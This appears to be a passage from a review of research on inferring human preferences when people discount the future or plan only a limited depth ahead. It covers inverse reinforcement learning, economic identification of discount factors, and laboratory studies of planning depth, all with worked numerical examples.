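Analysts who assume that someone discounts the future still have to decide how steeply the person does so. Suppose someone chooses a reward of 1 one step away over a reward of $x$ three steps away. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, they compare $\gamma$ with $\gamma^3x$, so their choice implies that $x$ is below $1/\gamma^2$. An analyst who assumes that $\gamma$ is 0.5 would infer that $x$ is below 4, while one who assumes 0.9 would infer that it is below about 1.23.

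Now suppose $x$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The person compares 0.5 with 0.375 and takes the nearer reward. An analyst who assumes 0.9 rules out the true value of $x$. If the analyst initially considered every value from 0 to 5 equally likely, they would now infer an 81% chance that the distant reward is worth less than the near one. If they could give the person one of the two immediately, they would wrongly pick the near one. With the correct factor, they would infer from the same choice a 75% chance that the distant reward is worth more.

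A small error in $\gamma$ would do little harm here, unlike in Skalse and Abate's worst cases. But someone's patience is hard to guess, so the error may not be small.

### Impatience, inability and shortcuts

People use "short horizon" for three different things. An impatient person knows about a distant reward but cares less about it because it comes late. A short-sighted person would care about it as much as a near one, but can't look that far ahead. An analyst may also assume a short horizon to save computing time or cope with scarce data, without believing that anyone plans that way.

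A helper should respect impatience and compensate for short-sightedness. Suppose a helper could make the person in the example wait for the reward of 3. If the person has a discount factor of 0.5, they value the delayed reward at 0.375 and the one they gave up at 0.5, so the helper has overridden their preference. If they don't discount but look only two steps ahead, waiting gives them 3 instead of 1, and the helper could probably have persuaded them by pointing out the larger reward. This advice depends on treating impatience as a real preference. Evans and colleagues did not treat it as one, so on their view a helper should compensate for impatience too.

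Other choices can tell these two people apart. Only the short-sighted person would give up the near reward for 1.5 two steps away, and only the impatient person would give it up for 5 three steps away. Kim and colleagues show more generally that no exponential discount factor can reproduce a sum that stops after a fixed number of steps.

These tests work only if the impatient person discounts exponentially. Someone could care fully about the next two steps and not at all about anything later. If they also don't foresee their own changes of mind, they will make exactly the same choices as someone who can't see past two steps. An analyst couldn't tell from choices made under fixed conditions which of them needs help planning. An experimenter could make planning easier without changing the rewards or delays, for example by providing a map or more time to think. If the person then chose differently,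 planning was at least part of the problem. If they didn't, they might be impatient, or they might not have used the map or the extra time.

### Several experts with one reward

Yao and colleagues try to infer discount factors by comparing experts. They assume that the experts share one reward function and differ only in how steeply they discount. In intensive care, for example, some clinicians take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. Yao and colleagues interpret this more aggressive approach as a sign of a smaller discount factor, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's state.

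A second person can narrow the answer in the earlier example. Suppose this person faces the same choice and waits for the distant reward. If the analyst knows that the two people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and share a value of $x$, then $x$ must be between 1.23 and 4. If the analyst doesn't know the factors, the choices only imply that

$$\gamma_1^2\,x<1<\gamma_2^2\,x.$$

The distant reward must therefore be worth more than 1, and the second person must be more patient than the first. Any $x$ above 1 fits if the analyst picks suitable factors.

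Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms. One is for experts who always take the best action, and it extends Ng and Russell's method, which chooses the reward that maximizes the margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives. The obvious extension adds up the margins of all the experts and searches over discount factors as well as rewards. In some cases this assigns the same discount factor to two experts who behave differently. Since they also share a reward, both can be optimal only if their actions are equally good wherever they differ, which would make the difference in their behavior arbitrary.

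To avoid this, the algorithm takes a set of candidate factors and first finds $\Omega_k$, the states and alternative actions for which expert $k$'s own choice can be strictly better. It then looks for the reward function that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible:

$$\max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_K}\;\max_R\;\min_{k,\;(s,a)\in\Omega_k}\big[Q_k(s,\pi_k(s))-Q_k(s,a)\big]-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1.$$

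Here $Q_k$ uses the factor $\gamma_k$, every expert's policy must be optimal, and the last term favours reward functions that are mostly zero. Linear programming finds the best reward function for given factors. The search over factors uses Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few trials when each one takes a lot of computation.

The other algorithm is for noisy experts and extends the maximum causal entropy method. When the discount factors are known, analysts usually look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is an easier problem with the same answer. Yao and colleagues proved that this substitution fails when the factors are unknown, because the answer that makes the recorded actions most probable may not reproduce the experts' behaviour.

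The likely reason is that the score adds up the logarithms of the action probabilities and discounts later ones by the factor that the analyst is trying to infer. These logarithms are negative, so lowering the factor can improve the score even if the fit gets worse. For an expert who tosses a fair coin at every step, the score is $-6.9$ with a factor of 0.9 and $-1.4$ with 0.5. The algorithm therefore fixes a set of factors, checks whether any reward reproduces all the policies, and then tries another set.

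### What a wrong set of factors does

For noisy experts, an analyst can count equations to see how much the behaviour determines. If expert $k$ has inverse temperature $\beta$, then for every state and action

$$\frac1\beta\log\pi_k(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s')+\gamma_kV_k(s')\big]-V_k(s).$$

The analyst knows the left side and has to find the rewards $R$ and each expert's values $V_k$. With ten states and two actions, two experts give 40 equations in 30 unknowns, and three experts give 60 equations in 40 unknowns.

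If the assumed factors are wrong, the equations may have no solution, and the analyst can then tell that something is wrong. But Yao and colleagues show that the equations may also have a unique solution, up to a constant, that isn't the true reward. The analyst would then have no sign of the error, because the wrong reward would fit perfectly and have no competing explanation.

Yao and colleagues checked how often this happens in three small problems, trying factors from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.01. With three experts, only the true combination of factors allowed any reward to reproduce all the policies. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of factors had its own reward that reproduced both policies, so the fit could not identify the true pair. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

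Yao and colleagues' evidence comes from three problems that they designed, with complete knowledge of each expert's policy. They leave the general conditions for identifying the reward to future work. Rawat and Rust summarise the paper as showing that rewards and discount factors can both be identified from experts with different planning horizons, which is broader than the evidence.

The algorithms recovered less than the grid search did. In the simplest problem, the version for optimal experts learned factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but had the wrong values. As the two-person example would suggest, optimal choices show who is more patient more readily than they show by how much. The inferred rewards were still useful, with an average error in new tasks of at most 0.04 in five of the six combinations of algorithm and problem, and 0.21 in the other.

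All of this depends on the experts having the same reward. A clinician who takes patients off a ventilator early may place more value on their comfort that day. Another may do the same because they haven't thought through what could happen next week. The analyst could mistake either for a colleague with a smaller discount factor.

### One person in different situations

Economists have tried to infer the discount factor by comparing situations instead of people, although Rawat and Rust note that economists often just assume a value. The comparison relies on an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that something affects a person's future prospects without affecting what they get from acting today.

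For example, suppose someone decides each evening whether to go out. Staying in is worth 0 and leads to no further choices. Going out has the same unknown value today in two situations, $a$ and $b$, but it leads to an invitation tomorrow that is better in $a$. The analyst can work out how much better from what the person does tomorrow. In the econometric version of the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, the prospect of a choice is worth $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the person takes the zero-value option. If they turn down the invitation 10% of the time in $a$ and 50% of the time in $b$, tomorrow is worth 2.30 in $a$ and 0.69 in $b$, a difference of 1.61.

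Now suppose they go out today 69% of the time in $a$ and 50% of the time in $b$. The log odds of going out differ by 0.80. The value of today's outing is the same in both situations, so it cancels, and the discount factor is $0.80/1.61\approx0.5$.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) showed that each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, although economists had commonly thought that it determined the factor. Suppose $a$ is better than $b$ by 1 tomorrow and worse by 1 the day after, and the log odds of going out today differ by 0.24. Then $\gamma-\gamma^2=0.24$, and $\gamma$ could be 0.4 or 0.6. A difference of 0.30 would contradict the restriction, because no discount factor makes $\gamma-\gamma^2$ greater than 0.25.

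A model of people who are especially drawn to immediate rewards needs two discount factors, one that applies again with each step of delay and one that applies once to everything that isn't immediate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that an analyst then needs at least two exclusion restrictions. In practice, a single variable often supplies more than two because it takes many values.

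These methods measure how much the future affects a choice, but not why. Someone who can't think as far ahead as tomorrow will go out equally often in $a$ and $b$. The analyst will calculate a discount factor of zero, the same as for someone who doesn't care about tomorrow.

### Why an analyst might assume less foresight

An analyst can sometimes match an expert's behaviour better by assuming the expert is less patient than they are. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to reduced overfitting, which occurs when a flexible model fits chance patterns in a small sample. With a shorter horizon, fewer policies can be optimal, so there are fewer ways to overfit.

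Let $\gamma_0$ be the expert's discount factor, $\hat\gamma$ the analyst's smaller one, $N$ the number of recorded choices, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ the number of policies that could be optimal at $\hat\gamma$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy the analyst ends up with is worse than the expert's by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac1{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

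The square-root term comes from errors in the inferred reward. It increases with $\hat\gamma$, because more policies are possible and the errors add up over more steps. The other term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which falls to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The total can therefore be lowest at an intermediate value of $\hat\gamma$.

The bound shows why a shorter horizon might help, but it is too loose for choosing one. Suppose rewards are at most 1, the true discount factor is 0.99, and there are 100 states, 100 recorded choices and 95% confidence. At $\hat\gamma=0.9$, the bound is at least 127 even if only one policy could be optimal, although no policy can be worse than the best one by more than 100.

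The argument about counting policies also depends on the strong assumption that the analyst already knows which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Xu and colleagues calculate that only one policy can be optimal at $\hat\gamma=0$, whereas for discount factors near 1 the number can reach at least $(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}|S|$, or 5,120 with ten states and three actions. If the analyst lacks that knowledge, the count of one is wrong. The reward function $R_\pi$, which rewards people for whatever they do, then makes every policy optimal for a one-step planner, so shortening the horizon rules none of them out.

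The better evidence comes from experiments. Xu and colleagues tested two standard IRL methods in four kinds of grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two kinds had rewards at a few goal squares, and the other two had rewards that depended on nearby objects. They counted as mistakes the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The assumed discount factor that gave the fewest mistakes was below 0.99 for every amount of data. When data were limited, mistakes typically fell as the assumed factor rose, then increased sharply.

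An analyst can find a good factor without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the recorded choices, tried 20 factors, and kept the one that gave the fewest errors on the held-back choices. This did almost as well as picking the factor with access to the expert's full policy, and consistently better than using the true factor.

Every expert in these experiments had a discount factor of 0.99, so when a low factor predicted best, it reflected the data and the fitting method rather than the expert's patience. An analyst who treated that low value as an estimate of patience would mistake a patient agent for an impatient one.

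The experiments also measured only whether actions matched, and Shah, Gundotra and colleagues found that matching actions don't guarantee a good inferred reward. Xu and colleagues' guarantee covers the policy produced by planning with the inferred reward over the shorter horizon. It doesn't extend to a helper who plans further ahead with the same reward.

### Ten steps in Google Maps

An analyst may also shorten part of the calculation because the full version is too slow. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues inferred how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. A planner that finds only the best route needs little computation, but it does not account for drivers who take another one. A maximum entropy planner does so by giving every route a probability, which takes far more computation on a large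 road network.

Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the expensive planner for the first $H$ steps and the cheap one for the rest. For a recorded trip and a provisional reward function, it works as follows:

1. Find the best route to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of computing shortest paths.
2. Work back through $H$ steps to calculate the probability of each turn.
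3. Starting from points on the recorded trip, follow these random turns for $H$ steps, then take the best route to the destination.
4. Adjust the reward function so that the simulated routes look more like the recorded one.

Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. They call it the largest published real-world application of IRL they know of. According to Kim and colleagues, a horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one, so the shorter horizon saved computation without loss of accuracy. The 16 to 24% improvement, however, is for the whole system, not for the ten-step horizon.

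Kim and colleagues, who let planning depth vary from state to state, list this method among those that fix one depth for everybody. That could mislead readers about the ten steps, which limit how far ahead the model allows for random choices. The drivers' foresight has no limit. If a bridge were closed forty turns ahead, a driver who could see only ten turns ahead would carry on towards it. The driver in Barnes and colleagues' model would avoid it from the start, because the best route beyond the tenth turn already takes the closure into account. The success of a ten-step horizon is therefore no evidence that people plan routes ten steps ahead.

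### Horizons that are too short or too long

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong horizon. The analyst is a robot that has never seen anyone act. It infers what a person called Alice wants from just the state of the room where she has been living. If a vase she could easily have knocked over is unbroken, she was probably taking care to avoid it.

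The robot considers every history of $T$ steps that could have led to the present state $s_0$, and looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make this state most probable:

$$P(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

The paper calls $T$ Alice's planning horizon. $T$ is both the number of steps she has been acting and the number she planned for, so the test can't separate an error about how far ahead she planned from an error about how long she has been acting.

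When the assumed $T$ was too short, the robot stayed uncertain about what Alice wanted, because one or two actions could serve many different goals. When $T$ was too long, the effect depended on the kind of preference. The robot still learned what to avoid, and with more confidence. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it with probability 5% at each step. The vase would survive ten steps 60% of the time but a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time, so an intact vase is much stronger evidence that Alice was being careful if the history is longer.

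The robot did worse at learning what Alice wanted done. In one environment, she had put two apples in a basket. She probably wanted apples if she had been collecting them for only a few steps, but she can't have wanted them much if she had been there for a hundred. Assuming that she had a hundred steps when she had only a few is the same mistake as assuming that the climber could see the summit when she couldn't. In both cases, the analyst overestimates a person's opportunity to pursue something and concludes that they didn't value it.

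In another environment, a toy train stopped if it went ten steps without a new battery, and Alice had recently replaced one. When the robot assumed a history of a hundred steps, it had to suppose that she waited until the 98th step to replace the battery. Hardly any reward function makes that likely, and the robot's performance fell.

These errors did limited damage because the robot also had explicit instructions, such as going to a particular door. With the wrong $T$, it did about as well as it would have by following those instructions alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues caution that this robustness may be specific to their grid worlds. People often make long plans with many stages, and a robot that assumes too short a horizon could mistake an unfinished stage for the goal. If it saw a house halfway through a renovation, it might conclude that the owner liked bare walls.

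## 2012 to 2025: measuring how far people plan when the reward is known

Psychologists who study planning reverse the usual problem. They set the payoffs themselves, so they know the reward $R$ and use people's choices to infer the bound $b$:

$$P(b\mid D,R)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R,b)\,P(b).$$

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Nobody can observe planning directly, so researchers mostly fit several models of it to people's choices and compare how well each predicts those choices.

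If the best move also looks best at first glance, people should choose it however far ahead they plan, so the choice can't show how far they planned even when the reward is known. Experimenters therefore design tasks in which short-sighted and far-sighted people act differently, for example by including a large gain that can only be reached by first taking a loss.

Experimenters also have to assume that participants want the points, which is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour. They often offer money to make this more plausible, but the amounts are small. In one study described below, pay ranged from £7 to £30 over 350 or 500 trials, so about 5 to 7 pence was at stake per trial. A participant who didn't think that was worth the effort could look like one who was unable to plan any further.

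### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six positions. Two buttons led from each position to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Participants made between two and eight moves per trial, and an eight-move trial had 256 possible sequences. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

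A model that examined every sequence to the end gave the higher value to the action people chose 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Huys and colleagues then let the search stop at random after each move, with everything beyond that point counting as zero. Their pruning model used one stopping probability after large losses and another after all other moves:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-p)\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad p=\begin{cases}p_{\text{loss}}&\text{after a large loss,}\\p_{\text{other}}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

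For example, a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 40 in total. Someone who stops half the time after a large loss values the pair at $-100+0.5\times140=-30$, and someone who always stops values it at $-100$.

The pruning model fitted better than the one with a single stopping probability, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The best model predicted 91% of choices, but it also included an attraction to positions that had been rewarding, so pruning doesn't account for the whole improvement.

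Pruning is easy to mistake for a preference. Huys and colleagues point out that someone who considers the whole sequence, but feels the loss of 100 as if it were 240, would also value the pair at $-100$. An IRL analyst who assumed full planning could therefore infer an extreme dislike of losses. Raising the later gain to 300 would help distinguish the two explanations, because the person who hates losses would then accept the loss, while the person who always stops planning at the loss would still refuse.

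Huys and colleagues tested this alternative by estimating how heavily each person weighed each gain and loss. People weighed the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but adding pruning to the model still improved the fit.

People also pruned when it cost them money. In the group with a loss of 140, an equally good sequence always avoided the loss, so pruning saved effort without reducing earnings. In the other groups, pruning could mean missing the best sequence, and this cost the most when the loss was only 70. The estimated tendency to prune did not differ between groups, and 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. Huys and colleagues interpret pruning as a reflex rather than a calculated way of saving effort. However, with only about 15 people per group, they could have missed a moderate difference.

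The attraction to familiar positions could also mislead an analyst. With one move left, participants in one position could gain 20 or lose 20. The losing move led to a position from which they could often reach the largest gain when they had moves left, but now they would have none. They still made the losing move about 40% of the time. An analyst who didn't know the payoffs might conclude that they liked being in the position it led to.

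### What people use beyond the last step

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people plan a few steps and then rely on values they have learned from experience:

$$Q_k(s_0,a_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^kQ_{\text{habit}}(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

With $k=0$, the person acts purely from habit.

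They tested this on 30 students. Each trial began with a choice between two pictures, which led to one of two screens with another pair of pictures. The second choice led to one of four end states, only one of which held a point. Each picture led to its usual result 70% of the time and to an unusual one otherwise. The point stayed in the same place for about five trials and then moved.

The students' next first choice after winning a point reveals how far they planned:

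| How they reached the point | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses habit | Uses habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result, then usual result | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual, then usual | switch | switch | repeat |
| Unusual, then unusual | repeat | switch | repeat |

Someone who plans both steps aims for the end state that held the point, while someone who plans only one step aims for the second screen they saw last time, because winning there raised its learned value.

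Fifteen students had 2 seconds for each response and the other fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups' first choices fitted a mixture of planning both steps and planning one step then relying on habit, with no sign of pure habit. The hurried group relied less on planning both steps. This is fairly good evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower, although the groups were small. The hurried students also completed 500 trials instead of 350, and the extra practice could have strengthened their habits.

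These results seem to conflict with those of Huys and colleagues, who tried replacing the parts of the search that people had skipped with learned values and found no improvement. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the three-stage task, a person who planned one step and counted the rest as zero would have no reason to prefer either picture, because the only reward came at the end. In the task with six positions, a position's value depended on how many moves were left, so its average value from past trials was a poor guide.

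When inferring preferences, an analyst who gives zero value to everything beyond the planning depth will overestimate how far ahead a person with good learned values looks.

### Thinking for as long as it pays

Planning depth may depend on what a person expects to gain from thinking. Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Someone who doesn't think about B takes A and gets 5. Someone who works out B's value first gets 8 half the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of 6.5. Thinking about B is therefore worthwhile if the extra 1.5 outweighs the effort. If B could be worth only 0 or 4, thinking about it would gain nothing, because A would be better either way.

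*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a planner chooses what to think about next by this kind of comparison. The study had people uncover values with a mouse and tracked its movements to see how they planned, instead of inferring this only from their final choices. People broadly followed the optimal strategy and adapted to different problems in ways no single rule of thumb could explain. They also departed from it systematically, perhaps because of limits the model left out. Uncovering a value with a mouse may also take a different kind of effort from working it out mentally, so estimates of mental effort from this task may not apply elsewhere.

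Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, that people also plan further ahead as they become more skilled. They used a game that is simpler to model than chess but leaves more room to plan than most laboratory tasks. Two players try to get four tokens in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the game has about $10^{16}$ unfinished positions. Their model scores a position by adding up weighted patterns of tokens and then explores the most promising sequence of moves. It sometimes leaves out patterns, to mimic how people overlook them. An earlier version of the study, by van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), also checked the model against response times and eye movements.

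Kuperwajs and colleagues report that stronger players planned further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. Researchers who fit a model in which players differ only in planning depth could mistake oversights for shallow planning.

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents a model in which experience leads to shallower planning, because learned values become more accurate and further planning adds less. The model could be right even if experience deepens planning in a board game. Learned values are most useful to someone who faces the same few choices repeatedly, and a board game keeps producing new positions.

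### Adapting to the problem

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked whether people plan only as far as a problem requires. Players had to trace a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems and earned more points for finishing sooner. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who tried at least 80 problems.

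The researchers measured planning depth in gems. A planner of depth $n$ finds the shortest path that collects $n$ gems, follows it and plans again. Always going to the nearest gem solved some problems, but in others it led to a dead end, and solving them required planning up to eight gems ahead. They ran each of eight planners 500 times per problem and compared the number of gems it collected with the number people collected before they first turned back.

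The planner with the minimum depth needed for a problem usually matched people best. Overall, a model that adjusted its depth to each problem did better than any fixed-depth model. The method may partly explain this, because a person who solves a problem without turning back will resemble the planners that can solve it, however the person found the path. Eluchans and colleagues claim only that people seemed to adapt their depth, not that people used their algorithm.

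Allowing for occasional random moves also weakens this claim. The fit improved, but the researchers could no longer distinguish the adaptive model from one that always planned eight gems ahead, so the results could also come from people who plan far ahead and make more mistakes on hard problems. Random moves described people's errors better than a Boltzmann rule did.

Players often took routes through well-connected points on the grid instead of the shortest path, perhaps to avoid dead ends. An analyst who assumed perfect planning might infer that they enjoyed the detour.

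### Measuring what a driver notices

The drivers that Banerjee and colleagues model are limited in what they notice, not in how many steps they look ahead. At the start, each driver chooses the subset $C$ of objects to plan with, with probability

$$P(C\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{V(s,\pi_C)-|C|+\sum_i\lambda_i\,n_i(C)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the policy that would be best if only the objects in $C$ existed, $V(s,\pi_C)$ is what that policy earns on the real road, and $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in $C$. A negative $\lambda_i$ means the driver tends to ignore objects of type $i$. The analyst knows the reward and looks for the values of $\lambda$ that make the driver's actions most probable, summing over all the subsets the driver might have noticed.

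If a driver crosses ice, standard IRL could infer that the driver likes ice, while attention-aware inverse planning could infer that the driver didn't notice it. A helper should warn a driver who didn't notice the ice, but might leave alone one who likes it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether IRL could at least reproduce the behaviour of a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true reward and let it adjust the noise, the discounting and added bonuses for driving on ice. The original driver used two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted IRL driver mostly used one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This shows that a few plausible bonuses can't imitate limited attention, but the analyst wasn't free to give every action in every state its own reward, so some other reward might.

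Some habits were hard to measure even when the model was correct. In simulations with 1,000 drivers, the method recovered habits concerning ice and traffic cones fairly well, but was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers who tend to ignore parked cars usually notice one that matters, so the habit has little effect on their behaviour.

The larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of road data from a self-driving car company. The other cars followed their recorded paths, while a trained program drove the car under study and attended to one other vehicle at a time. The method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. This shows that the calculation can work in realistic traffic, but not that it can measure what people notice, because the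 researchers generated the driving with the same model they used to interpret it. They also kept each driver's attention fixed throughout a scene, whereas a person may suddenly notice a car.

### What thinking time adds

The time people take to choose is further evidence about both preferences and planning. Ho and Griffiths describe a family of models in which people gather evidence until one option seems better. In the simplest version, the evidence is noisy but on average favours the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value, $d$. The person chooses when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold $a$. With the noise set to a standard level,

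$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac ad\tanh(ad).$$

The left-hand formula is the Boltzmann model with $\beta=2a$, so an analyst who sees only choices can infer only the product of $a$ and $d$. If one person has $a=1$ and $d=1$, and another has $a=2$ and $d=0.5$, both pick the better option 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 3.05. If the analyst knows that both gather evidence equally well, they can infer from these times that the second person cares less about the difference between the options.

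Inferring from a slow choice that the options are close in value works best when people already know what each option leads to. When they have to plan, a choice may also be slow because the problem is hard. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million online chess games in which players, especially strong ones, thought longer in positions where deeper planning would improve their move more. An analyst who treated every long pause as near-indifference would misread these players.

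Thinking time can also be a weak clue to how well someone plans. In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, people who searched mazes more accurately tended to spend longer on their first decision and less time on later ones, as if they had planned at the start. But the regression for first decisions implies that fitted planning accuracy explained only about 1.4% of the variation in decision times.

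*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* found in experiments that people expect others to act more from habit when those others are under time pressure or distracted. An analyst could likewise allow for shallower planning when someone is in a hurry.

### Using a measured depth elsewhere

These studies give little reason to expect that planning depth measured in a game can be used to infer people's preferences from their everyday behaviour. Depth varies between people, and *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* found that older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones. In the same study, nearly everyone planned further when a task allowed more moves. Huys and colleagues found that a person's search can also stop earlier along one path than another, depending on where the losses are.

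The studies measure planning depth in different units. A step is a button press in one experiment and reaching a gem several squares away in another. Eluchans and colleagues cite estimates that top chess players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another estimate of 13.8 for grandmasters.

Some differences between people may be more stable than how far each person plans. In Keramati and colleagues' experiment, students who relied more on habit at one stage also did so at the next. But both measurements came from the same task, so they don't show that the person who plans furthest in a game will also plan furthest when choosing a pension.

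An analyst could instead measure how much effort thinking takes a person in one situation, and use that to calculate how far they would plan in a new one. But the calculation also depends on the rewards. Researchers set these in the laboratory, but elsewhere they are what the analyst wants to find out. Suppose A is worth 5 to someone, B is equally likely to be worth 0 or $x$, and working out which takes effort equivalent to losing 1. The effort is worthwhile only if $0.5(x-5)$ is more than 1, so only if $x$ is above 7. If the person ignores B, they may be unable to think that far ahead, or $x$ may be 7 or less. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate planning depth and reward from the same behaviour, and let the depth change with the situation.

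## From 2021: fitting planning limits to records of human behaviour

A driver merging onto a busy road has to guess what the driver in the next lane will do, while that driver is making the same kind of guess about them. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) inferred drivers' rewards together with how many levels of this reasoning each driver used. The model limits only how far drivers reason about each other, so they can plan any number of steps ahead.

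A driver at level 0 treats the other car as a stationary object and takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. A driver at level 1 assumes the other driver is at level 0, a driver at level 2 assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. Drivers above level 0 choose by the Boltzmann rule, given that assumption. Drivers who want the same thing can therefore behave differently. A level-1 driver may give way because they expect the other car to carry on regardless, while a level-2 driver may go first because they expect the other car to give way. An analyst who assumed that everyone was at level 1 would have to attribute the second driver's behaviour to their reward, such as little concern for safety.

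The method starts with every level equally probable and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action. It then adjusts its estimates of the weights that drivers place on progress, comfort and safety to make the recorded actions more probable, averaging over the levels. It repeats both steps.

Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 recorded merges and tested it on 15 others. Simulations with the inferred rewards and levels reproduced who gave way 93% of the time. The figure was 73% when the analyst assumed level 1 for both drivers, and 60% when each driver responded to the path that the other actually took. In one test merge, both simulated level-1 drivers gave way until the end of the lane forced one to go.

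The assumption about reasoning also changed the inferred preferences. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, and the driver already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. When the analyst assumed level 1 for both, both seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues favour their own result partly because it matches the intuition that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. That is plausible, but these drivers' true preferences are unknown, and the researchers could compare inferred rewards with true ones only for simulated agents that reasoned exactly as the model assumes.

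### Adding up over budgets

The agents that Jacob and colleagues model draw a new search budget $b$ for every decision. The researchers divide the demonstrators into groups, such as chess players with similar ratings. Group $i$ has its own distribution of budgets, with parameters $\eta_i$, and all groups share a reward function with parameters $\theta$. The method looks for the parameters that maximise

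$$\sum_i\;\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\sum_b p(b\mid\eta_i)\,\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,b),$$

where $D_i$ contains the recorded decisions of group $i$. The inner sum is the probability of an action when nobody knows how long the person searched. They also place a prior on the parameters.

For example, suppose a chess player has to examine 50 positions to find a winning move. A player who searches that far plays the move 90% of the time, and one who stops earlier plays it 10% of the time. If the player's budget reaches 50 in 30% of decisions, the probability of playing the move is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34$. Suppose another winning move takes only five positions to find, and the budget reaches five in 95% of decisions. The player plays that move with probability 0.86. The same distribution of budgets predicts more mistakes when the winning move takes more search to find, even if the two moves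 are equally valuable.

This calculation could take a long time, because the analyst has to work out what the person would do with every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. Each stage of such an algorithm builds on the one before it. To find the action for every budget from 1 to 100, the analyst runs the search once for 100 steps and notes the answer after each step. Running a separate search for each budget would take $1+2+\dots+100=5{,}050$ steps. A planner that divided its time among the options in advance would have to start again for each budget.

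### Mazes, colours and chess

The first test used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits. Their planning depths were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each agent examined the squares it could reach within its planning depth, estimated their value with a rule of thumb based on the distance and reward of each exit, and chose a direction by the Boltzmann rule. The analyst knew the rule of thumb and had to infer the exits' rewards and the agents' depths.

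Jacob and colleagues' model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that gave every agent a depth of 20. Those two models are weak competitors, since random guessing would have been right 25% of the time if each prediction was a choice among four directions. The researchers also generated the data from the model they fitted, so the result shows that the method can recover its own parameters in favourable conditions, but it isn't evidence that anyone plans this way.

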